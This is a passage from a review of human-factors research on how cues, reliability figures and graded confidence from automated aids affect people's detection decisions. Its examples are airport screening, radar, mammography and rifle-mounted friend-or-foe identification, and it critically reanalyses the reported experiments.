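Cues can also make people more accurate without improving their vision. *The footprints of visual attention during search* describes a model in which the observer sees no more sharply but uses information only from the cued places. This model often predicts how much cues help. The cues help because there are fewer places where something harmless could be mistaken for a target. If each harmless spot has a 2% chance of looking like a gun, the chance that at least one does is 45% for 30 spots but only 8% for four. If guns are so obvious that the chance is 0.01% per spot, the total is just 0.3% even for 30 spots, so searching fewer of them barely improves accuracy.

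The amount of searching a cue saves therefore shrinks towards zero as the task gets easier, while some of the cue's drawbacks stay the same. That alone could produce the pattern Maltz and Shinar found, but only if their easy tasks were easy because there was little to search.

### How a cue can do harm

A cue may draw attention away from targets that have no cue, an effect known as attentional tunnelling. Warden and colleagues describe experiments by Yeh and colleagues in which soldiers received cues to possible enemy targets, either on a hand-held display or through a headset that laid an arrow over the scene. With the headset, soldiers detected fewer of the more important threats that had no cue. Warden's later experiments tested for this effect by hiding an uncued, high-priority target in scenes where people were looking for a routine one. In three experiments, on a desktop screen, in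 an augmented-reality headset and in virtual reality, cues improved search overall, and there was only a trend towards missing the uncued target.

A false mark also gives the user one more thing to check. *Automatic Target Cueing and Operator Performance with Enhanced APG-70 Synthetic Aperture Radar* (See, Davis and Kuperman, 1997) describes a 1986 radar study in which people found 67% of targets without cues, 93% when the software made no false marks, 90% when it made one per image, and 67% when it made three. If false marks only added checking, people would take longer but make few extra mistakes, unless they had a time limit.

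Cues can also shift the response criterion. A screener may accept weaker evidence inside a box and demand stronger evidence outside it. Frequent false alarms from the system make her less willing to act on a box, and frequent misses make her less willing to trust unmarked areas. Wickens and Colcombe report that Maltz and Shinar's data tend to support this. She could therefore miss a knife outside the box either because she never looked at it or because she looked and wanted more evidence. In both cases, her own false alarms outside the boxes would fall. Her d′ for unmarked areas would fall if she hadn't looked, but would stay the same if she had only raised her criterion. Recording her eye movements would test this more directly.

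Finally, she may stop searching too soon. After a box has led her to one weapon, she may not look for a second, which radiologists call satisfaction of search. If there is no box, she may move on before she has searched the whole bag. She has a strong incentive to stop early because she must inspect everything in a bag to be sure that it is clear, and nearly all the bags at an airport are clear. With the figures above, ruling out 40 objects takes 11.6 seconds, twice the average of 5.8 seconds for finding a target that is there. Early stopping would shorten searches and cause misses among the targets that take longest to find. A measure of search over time, like Maltz and Shinar's, could in principle distinguish early stopping from a shift in criterion.

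### Radar images with true and false cues

See and colleagues tested software meant to help aircrews find mobile missile launchers in radar images. Twelve observers, none of whom had used radar operationally, viewed 180 images once with cues and once without. Every image contained a Scud missile launcher, a truck of similar shape and a communications van. The observers clicked on the object they thought was the launcher, then rated their confidence from 1 to 6.

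The images came from three increasingly cluttered sites: open ground, a road beside a line of trees, and scrub with scattered pines. In the cued condition, each image had four boxes, which observers could switch off. On a third of the images from each site, all four boxes were on the background. On another third, one box was on the launcher and one was on the truck. On the rest, three boxes covered the three vehicles. The table shows the percentage of launchers that observers located correctly.

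| | Open ground | Treeline | Scrub | All sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No boxes, all images | 95 | 80 | 63 | 79 |
| Boxes, all images | 94 | 83 | 62 | 79 |
| No vehicle boxed | 100 | 61 | 51 | 71 |
| Launcher and truck boxed | 95 | 91 | 53 | 80 |
| All three vehicles boxed | 86 | 96 | 82 | 88 |

In the study by See and colleagues, the boxes made no difference to accuracy overall, but observers did worse with only false boxes than with no boxes (71% against 79%). The researchers conclude that reliable cues may help most where clutter makes the task difficult.

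The first conclusion is weaker than it looks because it compares different sets of images. The 79% covers all 180 images, but the 71% covers only the 60 on which the software had boxed no vehicle, and observers may have found those harder even without boxes. At each site, the average of the three results with boxes is within three percentage points of the result without them. The table would therefore look much the same if the boxes had no effect and the images differed in difficulty, or if the total harm from false boxes roughly cancelled out the total benefit of true ones. The observers had seen the same 60 images without boxes, so See and colleagues could have used those results for the comparison, but they used the unaided average for all the images.

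The same problem affects the results for open ground, the easiest site. Observers there were right every time when all the boxes were false, and did worst, at 86%, when all three vehicles had boxes. Boxing the truck along with the launcher might have made observers more likely to confuse the two, or those images might have been harder.

Response times and confidence ratings allow cleaner comparisons, because See and colleagues also reported them for the full set of images with and without boxes. On open ground, correct answers took 4.3 seconds with boxes and 3.2 without. In the scrub, they took 7.6 seconds with boxes and 8.4 without. The effect of the boxes on speed differed significantly between sites, although See and colleagues did not test the slowdown on open ground by itself. The search model predicts this pattern, with slower answers on easy images and faster answers on difficult ones,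 if people check the boxes. The boxes also raised confidence in the scrub from 3.1 to 3.8, while accuracy there went from 63% to 62%. On open ground, confidence barely changed.

The experiment tests the other explanations less well. Every image contained a launcher and observers had to click somewhere, so they had no yes-or-no criterion to shift. See and colleagues analysed response times only for correct answers, so it is unclear whether observers made mistakes because they stopped searching early.

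Their review of earlier work includes a study by Adams (1991) in which people identified ships in images with low, medium or high distortion. An aid suggested which ship it was and was right 60% or 90% of the time. People were more accurate with the aid at every level of distortion, and the benefit was largest when the aid was right 90% of the time and the images were highly distorted. However, this aid named the ship and did not direct anyone's search.

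### Augmented reality

Augmented-reality headsets can place a cue over the user's view of a scene. Warden and colleagues had 56 people look for one of 48 objects in a room, either unaided or with an arrow pointing to the object, a map showing its location, or a picture of it. The cues were always right for one group and wrong on 17% of trials for the other. The arrow and the map were more effective than the picture, both overall and when the cue was right. But when the cue was wrong, people were more likely to follow the most effective type without examining the object carefully.

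A picture doesn't show where the object is, so people still have to search, but they can compare what they find with the picture. With an arrow, they don't have to search, but they have to check the object against their memory. In the laboratory's earlier experiment with perfect cues, the arrow saved 5 seconds, the map 4 and the picture 1.

People may also lose more from a wrong cue when the cues are usually correct. In *Cue informativeness modulates attention benefits for both target and distractor cueing*, participants saw a cue that predicted the colour of a target, then looked for the target, a letter C with a gap on its left or right, among seven others. They were 236 milliseconds faster after a correct cue than after a wrong one when 75% of cues were correct, and 385 milliseconds faster when 92% were. These differences combine the benefit of correct cues with the cost of wrong ones.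 The cues also indicated a colour rather than a location.

Monfort, Graybeal and colleagues (2018), in *Reliability requirements for augmented reality in visual search tasks*, varied difficulty by changing how far away the vehicles were. Their 140 participants, students and online workers, clicked on tanks in simulated grassland scenes, most of which had icons hovering over suspected tanks. The icons' reliability ranged from 25% to 100%. The system's errors were tanks without icons for one group and icons over houses for the other. False icons hurt performance more than missing ones, and unreliable cues did more harm when the vehicles were farther away. The type of error affected people's trust and workload less than it affected their performance, so users may not notice how much a system's mistakes hurt their performance.

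False icons could well do more harm than missing ones, because a false icon adds something to look at, while a missing one leaves that part of the scene as it would have been without the system. But the two groups had different numbers of tanks to find. At 25% reliability, one group's scenes contained 36 tanks, 27 of them without icons, while the other's contained nine tanks and 27 houses with icons. The unaided scenes always came first, so practice could also have made the cues look more helpful than they were.

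Maltz and Shinar compared cues with no cues, while the finding about distance concerns how much it matters when cues are wrong, so the two results need not conflict, though they seem to. If a distant tank is hard to see, the user can't easily check the icon, so she gains more when it is right and loses more when it is wrong. Monfort and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which an aid's unreliability affected people only on difficult tasks, because they did well on easy ones anyway.

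Cues help overall only if the gains from right cues outweigh the losses from wrong ones. If a cue is right 83% of the time and a user finds 95% of targets alone, as observers did on open ground in the radar study, a right cue can add at most 5 percentage points. The cue then does harm overall if a wrong one lowers her detection rate by more than about 24 points. A user who finds only 63% of targets alone could miss every target when the cue was wrong and still find as many overall if a right cue added 13 points. Cues can therefore more easily reduce overall detection in easy tasks, even if each wrong cue does more harm in difficult ones.

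How much a cue helps also depends on where it is placed. Graybeal had soldiers search scenes without cues, with perfect cues and with cues placed at various distances from the threat. The cues helped substantially, but less when they were off target.

### Computer-aided mammography

In most of these experiments, the researchers chose when the cue would be wrong, but real software may make its mistakes on the same cases that people find difficult. Computer-aided detection software for mammograms, which marks areas that may be cancer, provides a test of what happens then.

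*How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues, 2013) reanalysed a British study in which 50 professionals, mostly radiologists and radiographers, read 180 mammograms, 60 of which showed cancer, both with and without the software's marks. The original study had found no significant difference in either sensitivity (the share of cancers found) or specificity (the share of healthy cases correctly cleared). Povyakalo and colleagues suspected that the software had helped some readers and harmed others, which the average did not show.

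They measured the difficulty of each cancer by the share of readers who missed it without the marks. They measured each reader's ability without the marks as

discriminating ability = sensitivity + specificity − 1

This score is 0 for someone who can't tell the two kinds of mammogram apart and 1 for a perfect reader. The 50 readers ranged from 0.37 to 0.76. Povyakalo and colleagues then modelled how the chance of finding a cancer, with and without the marks, depended on the cancer's difficulty and the reader's ability. They used the resulting plot to separate the six readers who scored at least 0.65 from the other 44, and the 15 cancers that at least half of the readers had missed from the other 45. The table shows the percentage of cancers each group found without help, and the percentage the software marked correctly.

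| | 45 easier cancers | 15 difficult cancers |
|---|---|---|
| 44 less discriminating readers | 90 | 29 |
| 6 most discriminating readers | 92 | 40 |
| Software alone | 82 | 27 |

With the marks, the 44 less discriminating readers found 1.6 percentage points more of the easier cancers (95% interval 0.3 to 2.8), or about 32 extra detections in nearly 2,000 readings. The six best readers found 14.5 points fewer of the difficult cancers (3.4 to 25.7), or about 13 fewer detections in 90 readings. That would lower their detection rate for difficult cancers to about 26%, below the other readers' rate without the marks.

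The software helped on easier cases and did harm on difficult ones, which is the reverse of the common reading. This may be because it failed to mark 11 of the 15 difficult cancers. Readers who notice something faint may dismiss it if the software hasn't marked it, and the best readers had the most such detections to lose. An aid that fails on the same cases people find difficult could therefore be least useful when they most need help.

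The evidence for harm to the best readers is tentative. Povyakalo and colleagues describe their analysis as exploratory, and they drew the boundaries between groups after seeing where the effects appeared, so the results are less certain than the intervals suggest. They also chose the six best readers by their scores without the software. Those scores may have been partly luck, and if the luck didn't recur when they read with the software, the drop would look like harm from the marks. Povyakalo and colleagues doubt this explanation because readers' ability and sensitivity without the marks were not significantly correlated, but the p-value was 0.08, so this is only weak evidence against it. The effect was also not significant for cancers the software had failed to mark correctly, where missing marks should have done the most harm.

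Two supplementary studies, including *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004), used sets of mammograms with many cancers that the software had failed to mark correctly. Radiologists found significantly fewer cancers with the software than without it. This supports the idea that wrong or missing marks mislead radiologists, though these errors were more common in the sets than they would be in practice.

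The trade publication Patient Care reported another study that separated marked and unmarked cancers. Among cancers visible as masses, doctors found 82.7% of the marked ones without the software and 83.1% with it. For unmarked masses, the figure fell from 37.4% to 30.1%. The masses the software missed were again much harder for doctors to find too. If these effects held generally, the software would have to mark about 95% of such cancers for the small gain on marked ones to offset the loss on unmarked ones.

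Three of the explanations could account for why readers detected fewer unmarked cancers. They may have looked less at unmarked areas, demanded more evidence there or stopped searching early. Sensitivity alone is not enough to distinguish between these explanations. If readers also recalled fewer healthy women for suspicious unmarked areas, they may have shifted their criterion and demanded more evidence. A record of where readers looked and for how long could show whether they looked less at unmarked areas or stopped early.

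Changing when the marks appear is one way to reduce the loss. Medical Xpress' *Interactive decision support system ups breast CA detection* (2013) describes software that hides its marks until the reader asks about an area. Readers detected malignant masses better with this system than with ordinary marks. They had to find a suspicious area first, so the marks could not influence their initial search. But readers who asked also saw a score for how suspicious the area was, which may explain part of the improvement.

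## Telling users how reliable the aid is overall

Users who know how often an aid's marks are right can decide in advance how much weight to give those marks. The simplest way to tell users this is to state the aid's overall reliability once. Much of the evidence on whether people can use such a figure comes from Canadian experiments with a rifle-mounted aid that helps soldiers tell friends from enemies.

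### An aid with one certain answer

In *Combat Identification (15au)*, Bryant (2009) describes the device as part of a summary of the military research project behind the experiments. An interrogator mounted on the gun sends a laser signal. If the signal reaches a friendly soldier, a transponder on that soldier's helmet decodes it and replies, and the aid reports "friend". If no reply comes back, the aid reports "unknown", because the person could be an enemy, a civilian or a friend without a working transponder.

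The "friend" answer was always correct in the experiments, as Du, Huang and Yang (2019) note in *Not all information is equal*. Only the "unknown" answer is therefore uncertain. How often it means an enemy depends on the ratio of enemies to friends and the share of friends with working transponders, which the soldier may not know. Suppose she meets 100 enemies and 100 friends, and 75 of the friends have working transponders. The aid reports "unknown" for the 100 enemies and the other 25 friends, so 80% of its "unknown" answers are enemies. If only 50 of the friends had working transponders, the figure would be 67%. If 75 had working transponders but she met only 10 enemies, it would be 29%.

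### What disclosure changed

Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) had 24 participants distinguish friends from enemies in a simulated combat task, with and without an aid. They varied the reliability of the aid's "unknown" answer and told half of the participants how reliable it was. This figure covers only one of the aid's two answers, so it doesn't measure the aid's overall reliability.

To test whether participants relied on the aid too much or too little, Wang and colleagues treated enemies as the targets, so that shooting an enemy was a hit and shooting a friend was a false alarm. They then calculated each participant's response criterion and compared it with the best possible one, given the share of enemies and how serious each type of error was. How often participants agreed with the aid would have been a poor measure of reliance, since they might have made the same decisions without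 it.

Suppose a soldier has a d′ of 2, and 80% of the people her aid reports as "unknown" are enemies. If both errors are equally bad, the optimal β is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, and her criterion c should be ln(0.25)/2 = −0.69. At 67% reliability it should be −0.35, and at 50%, when "unknown" gives no information, it should be 0. Suppose she actually shoots 88.5% of the enemies and 21.2% of the friends reported as "unknown". Her z values are 1.2 and −0.8, so her d′ is 2 and her c is −0.2. She leans towards shooting, but much less than she should. Her criterion would be right if only 60% of the people reported as "unknown" were enemies.

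By this standard she under-relies on the aid, but using the optimal criterion would nearly double the number of friends she shoots. Of the 100 enemies and 25 friends reported as "unknown", she misses 11.5 enemies and shoots 5.3 friends on average, for a total of 16.8 errors. With the optimal criterion she would miss 4.5 enemies and shoot 9.5 friends, for a total of 14.0.

Few armies would consider that an improvement. If shooting a friend is three times as bad as missing an enemy, the optimal β triples to 0.75 and the best criterion is −0.14, so the same soldier relies on the aid slightly too much. Whether a study finds over-reliance or under-reliance therefore depends on how bad the researchers assume each error is. Participants who are more averse to friendly fire than the researchers assume will appear to under-rely on "unknown".

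Comparing people who knew the aid's reliability with people who didn't avoids part of this problem, because both groups did the same task. Participants who knew the reliability adjusted their criterion to it more appropriately. Bryant reports that participants had difficulty estimating the aid's reliability themselves, and that telling them led to appropriate trust and reliance.

His summary does not include a gain in sensitivity from disclosure, and there is little reason to expect a large one. The figure shifts the user's criterion by the same amount for every "unknown" case, so d′ on those cases does not change. If the "friend" answers are counted too, a better criterion slightly raises the combined d′ of person and aid, because it makes fuller use of the difference between the two answers. In the example, the combined d′ would rise from 2.8 to 3.0, a change that an experiment with 12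 people in each group could easily miss.

General information unrelated to an aid can also move the criterion. In another of the project's experiments, 28 Canadian reservists patrolled a simulated village after reading a text that either mentioned a general threat or didn't. Those who expected a threat were more likely to report enemies. Their hit rate was not significantly higher, and they had a marginal increase in false alarms.

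Some authors cite the work on the rifle-mounted aid as Jamieson and Wang (2007), but Bryant's list of the project's publications has no such document. It includes a 2008 contractor report by Jamieson, Neyedli and Wang, *Developing Human-Machine Interfaces to Support Appropriate Trust and Reliance on Automated Combat Identification Systems*, and two conference papers by Wang, Jamieson and Hollands from the same year. It also lists, as forthcoming, their article *Trust and reliance on an automated combat identification system*, which *Human Factors* published in 2009. That article is the right reference for the claim that telling people how reliable an aid is leads them to set their criterion more appropriately. None of the three experiments on the aid that Bryant summarises compared easy targets with difficult ones.

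### Judging reliability from experience

People who don't know an aid's reliability have to infer it from its record, and this takes many cases even for someone who keeps perfect count. Suppose "unknown" means an enemy 80% of the time. In the first 20 "unknown" answers, there is about a 95% chance that between 13 and 19 of the people (65% to 95%) will be enemies, so the soldier could not distinguish this aid from one that is right 67% of the time. After 200 answers the range would narrow to roughly 74% to 86%. In combat she might not be able to keep such a count, because she might never learn who many of the people were.

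Even a good estimate of an aid's reliability may not determine how much someone relies on it. In the first of the three experiments, participants who believed the aid was more reliable trusted it more, and those who trusted it more relied on it more. The link between belief and reliance was much weaker. Bryant takes this as a sign that belief affects reliance through trust, which would fit Lee and See's distinction between trust and reliance.

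The correlations are consistent with that reading but are only weak evidence for it. If belief affects reliance only through trust, the correlation between belief and reliance should equal the correlation between belief and trust multiplied by the correlation between trust and reliance. For example, two correlations of 0.6 would give 0.36, but with 24 people a correlation must exceed about 0.40 to be statistically significant. The theory therefore predicts a weak correlation between belief and reliance, but we would also expect one if belief had no effect on reliance.

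The second experiment tested whether differences between the simulated aid and real prototypes mattered, such as how the soldier activates the aid and what form its answer takes. These differences changed participants' trust but generally not their reliance. Designers who want to know whether a display helps people use an aid better should therefore measure what people do with the aid, because a display could change their answers to a trust questionnaire without changing their decisions.

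Knowing about a fault is also less useful than knowing how likely an answer is to be right. Bryant and Smith (2011), in *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification*, gave 24 people a tracker that showed the positions of friendly forces 10 seconds late. This increased false alarms, and participants leaned strongly towards shooting whether or not the researchers had warned them about the delay. A soldier who knows the positions are out of date still needs to know the chance that the person in front of her is a friend who has just moved there.

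A warning may work better if it tells people which way an aid tends to err. Hollands described later research on this to the technology magazine Motherboard. According to its article *Can Soldiers Trust Guns That Tell Them Where to Shoot*, people who knew about an aid's bias identified targets more in line with it. This finding again concerns which way people's answers lean, and doesn't show that they became better at telling targets apart.

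### Building reliability into the display

A display can also show the aid's reliability at the moment of decision, so the soldier doesn't have to remember a figure. Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson (2011) compared four such displays, which showed reliability as either a pie chart or a random mesh, and either in the same graphic as the identification (integrated) or apart from it (separate). The mesh appears to be the graphic that Bryant describes as degrading and dimming as reliability falls.

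In Du and colleagues' summary, the integrated display and the mesh both made reliance more appropriate and increased sensitivity. Bryant's account of the project's own display experiment instead attributes the increased sensitivity to the degrading graphic and the more appropriate reliance to integrating the two pieces of information. Both accounts support combining the reliability with the identification, perhaps because a soldier who has to look in two places under time pressure will skip one of them.

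A gain in sensitivity is more surprising here than a shift in criterion, since a fixed figure can't improve d′ on the "unknown" cases. A display can improve it if the aid's reliability changes during the task. The soldier can then demand more evidence when "unknown" is less reliable, which improves her decisions over all the cases. A dimmed or broken graphic might also prompt her to look at the person for longer. In either case the display works partly like a confidence score, although it is based on the aid's current reliability and not on the particular person she is looking at.

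In Neyedli and colleagues' second experiment, the gain in sensitivity appeared only at the lower reliability levels. One speculative explanation is that when "unknown" nearly always means an enemy, people can do well by shooting whenever they see it, so the display format makes little difference. At lower reliability, soldiers would have to judge more cases by looking for themselves, so a format that keeps them looking could matter more. Because the experiments compared formats with one another, they are better evidence about how to show reliability than about whether to show it.

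### Why low reliability is different from difficulty

Low reliability makes the aid's answer less informative, but it doesn't indicate how well the soldier can see. A friend with a broken transponder may be standing ten metres away in full daylight, and an enemy in fog may be one of very few people in the area without a transponder. The result of the second experiment therefore doesn't by itself support the common reading that confidence displays help when the person is uncertain.

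The two also have opposite effects on how much a soldier can gain from the aid. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy a soldier gains on "unknown" cases by using their reliability perfectly, rather than ignoring it and judging by eye as if friends and enemies were equally common. Both kinds of error count equally.

| | "Unknown" is an enemy 67% of the time | "Unknown" is an enemy 80% of the time |
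|---|---|---|
| Hard to see (d′ = 1) | 3.9 | 12.2 |
| Easy to see (d′ = 3) | 0.5 | 1.7 |

Making the person harder to see increases the possible gain about sevenfold in either column. Lowering the aid's reliability from 80% to 67% cuts the possible gain by more than two thirds in either row. Treating a less reliable aid as a substitute for a more difficult target would therefore get the direction of the effect wrong.

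Kogler's *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability* (2003) varied both visibility and the reliability of an identification aid, so their effects can be separated. In this live-fire study, 12 military police soldiers wore goggles that let through different amounts of light, and their rifles carried an aid that was either 100% or 60% reliable. As expected, both visibility and reliability significantly affected soldiers' decisions to shoot, but neither significantly changed how many threats they missed. The two factors also did not interact significantly on missed threats, though 12 soldiers are too few to rule out an interaction. The study varied only how reliable the aid was, so it can't show what difference it makes to tell soldiers how reliable the aid is.

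People can become more or less willing to shoot when a feature that distinguishes friends from enemies becomes ambiguous, even if the aid's reliability and the visibility stay the same. In *Impact of Uncertain Cues on Combat Identification Judgments* (2009), Bryant and Smith had participants shoot enemies who differed from friends in uniform, equipment and behaviour, and made some of these features unreliable. Participants shot more friends when a friend might carry something normally associated with enemies, and fewer enemies when the uncertainty concerned the enemies' features. The researchers found a change in the criterion but no change in sensitivity.

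### Hit rate and predictive value

"This aid is 95% accurate" can mean several things, some of them nearly useless to the person making the decision. The rifle-mounted aid is an extreme example. Its hit rate, the share of enemies it reports as "unknown", is always 100%, because no enemy has a friendly transponder. The soldier needs the predictive value, which is the share of "unknown" answers that are enemies. This falls from 80% to 67% when the share of friends with working transponders drops from three quarters to half.

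The explosives detector that Huegli and colleagues tested was right 90% of the time, but only about 27% of its alarms were correct. Du and colleagues describe a hypothetical airport aid with a wider gap between these two figures. Its hit rate, correct rejection rate and overall reliability are all 95%, but only 1% of bags contain a threat. In 10,000 bags, it detects 95 of the 100 threats and raises 495 false alarms, so only 16% of its alarms are correct.

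Earlier studies gave users different figures, with mixed results. According to Du and colleagues, Dzindolet and colleagues (2002) had people look for camouflaged soldiers on 200 slides, then told half of them how many errors their aid had made in total. That half rated the aid more favourably. Walliser and colleagues (2016) found that people using an automatic target recognition system on four drones chose a better strategy and performed better when they knew the system's overall success rate. Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) told people that an aid's hit rate was "slightly under 100%" or "slightly above 50%" and saw no sign of a benefit compared with an earlier study whose participants were not told the hit rate.

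Du and colleagues therefore compared the figures directly in a study of 60 students at the University of Michigan. In each 10-second trial, a participant used a joystick to keep a drifting circle on a crosshair while an automated detector searched four drone images for a person. If it detected one, it gave a "Danger" alert. The participant could accept the detector's result or switch to the images to check, but could not steer the circle while looking at them. Each participant did 50 trials with a less reliable detector (d′ = 1.5) and 50 with a more reliable one (d′ = 3), and 30% of the trials contained a threat.

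The less reliable detector gave an alert on 13 of the 15 trials with a threat and 11 of the 35 without one. Its hit rate was therefore 87% (13 of 15 threats), and its positive predictive value was 54% (13 of 24 alerts). The table shows all the figures that the researchers disclosed.

| Figure | Share that it measures | Less reliable detector | More reliable detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall reliability | Judgements that were right | 74% | 90% |
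| Positive predictive value | Alerts with a threat | 54% | 78% |
| Negative predictive value | Silences without a threat | 92% | 97% |
| Hit rate | Threats with an alert | 87% | 93% |
| Correct rejection rate | Harmless trials with silence | 69% | 89% |

One group saw the overall reliability, the second saw both predictive values, and the third saw the hit and correct rejection rates. The researchers explained the figures and had participants calculate them in an example until they got them right, so the third group's difficulties were unlikely to come from not knowing what a hit rate was. But to use the hit rate, they also needed to know how common threats were, which the researchers did not tell them.

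The next table gives each group's averages, with the less reliable detector first. The total score combines up to 10 points for steering and up to 5 for detection.

| Figures disclosed | Alerts accepted unchecked | Silences accepted unchecked | Detection accuracy | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall reliability | 32% / 58% | 47% / 80% | 84% / 90% | 10.6 / 12.2 |
| Predictive values | 18% / 48% | 84% / 91% | 86% / 91% | 11.0 / 12.2 |
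| Hit and correct rejection rates | 33% / 55% | 38% / 60% | 85% / 90% | 9.9 / 11.4 |

People who knew the predictive values were much more willing to leave a silence unchecked, especially with the less reliable detector. That detector's silences were right 92% of the time, but its overall reliability was 74%, so the overall figure understated how reliable its silences were. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they accepted alerts or in trust.

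The type of figure also made no significant difference to how accurately people detected threats. The groups that saw the overall reliability or the predictive values spent less time checking images, so they steered better and had higher total scores than the third group. Total scores did not differ significantly between those two groups. For a screener who only examines bags, the experiment therefore gives little reason to expect that a better choice of figure would help her find more weapons, though it might save her time.

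Du and colleagues treat the predictive values as the ideal rates of acceptance. They argue that if 97% of silences are right, people should accept about 97% of them and check the rest. But people can't know which 3% to check, so this is a form of probability matching. It is better to check every silence if checking is worthwhile on average, and none if it isn't. A correct detection judgement earned at most five points. Checking a silence from the less reliable detector could therefore gain at most 0.4 points on average, because 8% of its silences were wrong. Checking one of its alerts could gain up to 2.3 points on average, because 46% of them were false.

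Given these numbers, a sensible participant might well have checked the alerts but not the silences. With the less reliable detector, the group given the predictive values came closest to doing this, accepting 84% of silences but only 18% of alerts without checking. The points at stake cast doubt on Du and colleagues' conclusion that participants checked alerts far more often than they should have. The ranking of the groups doesn't depend on the 97% standard, provided that checking a silence lost participants more in steering than it gained them in detection.

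All three groups received some information about reliability, so the experiment can't show whether giving users any of these figures is better than giving them none. It does suggest that the choice of figures matters, and people who buy an aid will often have only the least useful ones. Du and colleagues point out that doctors typically learn a new test's hit and correct rejection rates, which are called sensitivity and specificity in medicine.

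One reason to supply those rates is that, unlike predictive values, they don't in principle depend on how common targets are. If only 1% of trials had contained a threat, the more reliable detector would have had the same hit rate, but about 8% of its alerts would have been right instead of 78%. An airport would therefore have to calculate the predictive values for its own passengers, and recalculate them if threats became more or less common. Du and colleagues cite evidence that people reason more accurately with counts than with probabilities, so a screener might find "about 8 of every 100 alerts are real" more useful than either percentage.

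## Graded confidence compared with yes-or-no alerts

A stated reliability of 90% applies equally to every alert, while a graded aid also shows which alerts are more likely to be right. Researchers have compared graded aids with binary ones since the 1980s. Some studies found that people made better decisions with more levels of confidence, several found no difference, and a few found that people did worse.

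### What a cut-off discards

A yes-or-no aid shows the same red box whether it is 51% or 99% confident, but a few levels of confidence can restore most of the lost information. On crammed bags, the screener in the earlier example could reach 84.8% accuracy with a yes-or-no aid and 86.8% with full scores. With four messages, a strong and a weak version of each answer, she could reach 86.4%, which recovers about four fifths of the loss. This assumes that the aid's strong answers, given on 71% of bags, are right 92% of the time and its weak answers are right 64% of the time.

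The total loss is only two percentage points, though, which is hard to detect in a small experiment. If 12 people each judge 100 images with each display, the average difference between the displays has a standard error of about 1.5 points from chance alone.

Extra levels also make more work for the user, who has to notice which message appeared, remember what it means and require a different amount of evidence for each one. If she learns the meanings from experience, she has fewer cases of each message to learn from. Someone with little time might reasonably treat four messages as two.

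### Levels that add little information

An aid with more levels doesn't necessarily give the user more information. In *Response Criterion Placement Modulates the Effects of Graded Alerting Systems* (Swanson, 2010), 115 students looked for an abnormal shape among five simulated cells, using a binary aid, one of three graded aids or no aid, with 23 students in each group. All the aids had a d′ of 2. The graded aids gave a verdict of normal or abnormal only when their evidence was fairly strong, and otherwise showed a neutral message. The last two columns of the table show the best accuracy the model allows for people of two skill levels, not experimental results.

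| Aid | Images with a verdict | Verdicts that are right | Best accuracy, person's d′ = 1 | Best accuracy, person's d′ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 100% | 84% | 84.8% | 90.3% |
| Graded, few neutral messages | 82% | 90% | 86.1% | 91.2% |
| Graded, more neutral messages | 64% | 94% | 84.9% | 91.2% |
| Graded, mostly neutral messages | 47% | 96% | 81.9% | 90.1% |

Students did better with an aid than without one. They did slightly better with the graded aids than with the binary aid, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.15). Judging by the table, the true difference was probably small. A neutral message hides which way the aid was leaning, which offsets the advantage of more trustworthy verdicts. The experiment is therefore a weak test of confidence levels that accompany a yes-or-no answer instead of replacing it.

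The best-known study that failed to find a benefit from graded alerts has the same problem. In each of two experiments by Wickens and Colcombe, 12 student pilots kept a cursor on target with a joystick while watching a traffic display for aircraft that would pass within three miles. The two-level alert turned the display's border red or played the word "conflict". The three-level alert added an amber border or the word "traffic" for uncertain cases. The alert system made equal numbers of misses and false alarms in the first experiment, and four false alarms for every miss in the second.

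Pilots detected conflicts no better with three-level alerts than with yes-or-no alerts in either experiment. In the first, they also steered less accurately with three levels. In the second, the three-level alert reduced their sensitivity to conflicts when the steering was difficult. But the third level offered little, as the researchers' planned message frequencies show. The table gives the share of aircraft on a conflicting course after each message.

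| Message | Experiment 1, two levels | Experiment 1, three levels | Experiment 2, two levels | Experiment 2, three levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 78% | 81% | 72% | 71% |
| Uncertain | – | 48% | – | 50% |
| No alert | 29% | 28% | 18% | 14% |

The three-level aid gave pilots more messages to interpret but less information than the two-level aid. A pilot who relied on the aid alone could have been right 75% of the time with two levels but only about 70% with three. A useful middle level would have taken the doubtful cases out of the top level, making the remaining alerts more reliable. Instead, the top level was about as reliable as the plain alert, and the middle level was close to chance.

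In a dissertation, Colcombe reports four experiments with this type of traffic display. A lower alarm threshold hurt pilots' performance on their other tasks, and three-level alerts did not make up for this.

### Alarms that users cannot check

*Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, 2014) reports a clear benefit from extra alarm levels. In a simulated chemical plant, 44 students calculated orders while an alarm system checked the quality of 100 containers. The students decided whether to repair each container but could not inspect it themselves. They lost two points for each unnecessary repair or missed fault.

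Each of the three versions of the alarm had a d′ of 1.7 and gave 68 alerts. One version showed every alert in red, another used two colours, and the third used three. After a practice block, the researchers told participants how often alerts of each colour were right.

| System | Colour | Alerts | Alerts that are right | Alerts acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | Red | 68 | 43% | 38 |
| Three-level | Red | 16 | 88% | 16 |
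| | Yellow | 52 | 29% | 12 |
| Four-level | Red | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| | Amber | 18 | 50% | 12 |
| | Yellow | 34 | 18% | 1 |

Participants made significantly fewer wrong decisions with three levels than with the binary alarm, and fewer still with four. If they chose at random which alerts of each colour to act on, these response rates would give about 35 errors with the binary alarm, 22 with three levels and 18 with four. The improvement came from fewer unnecessary repairs. The number of missed faults and performance on the ordering task did not differ significantly.

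Graded alerts could reduce errors here, although scores added nothing in the earlier calculation for a user who can see nothing herself. In that example, every alarm was more likely to be right than wrong, so she should always have followed it. Here, most of the binary alarms were false. Because both kinds of error counted equally, the best response was to ignore every alarm, which would have given 29 errors. With three levels, acting only on red alerts would have given 17.

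The extra levels therefore let participants correct a threshold that was too low for the payoffs in the experiment. A binary alarm that went off only for the red and amber cases could have done the same. It would have been right 68% of the time, and following it would also have led to 17 errors. Wiczorek and colleagues raise this possibility because participants ignored nearly all the yellow alerts and may have treated them like a green light.

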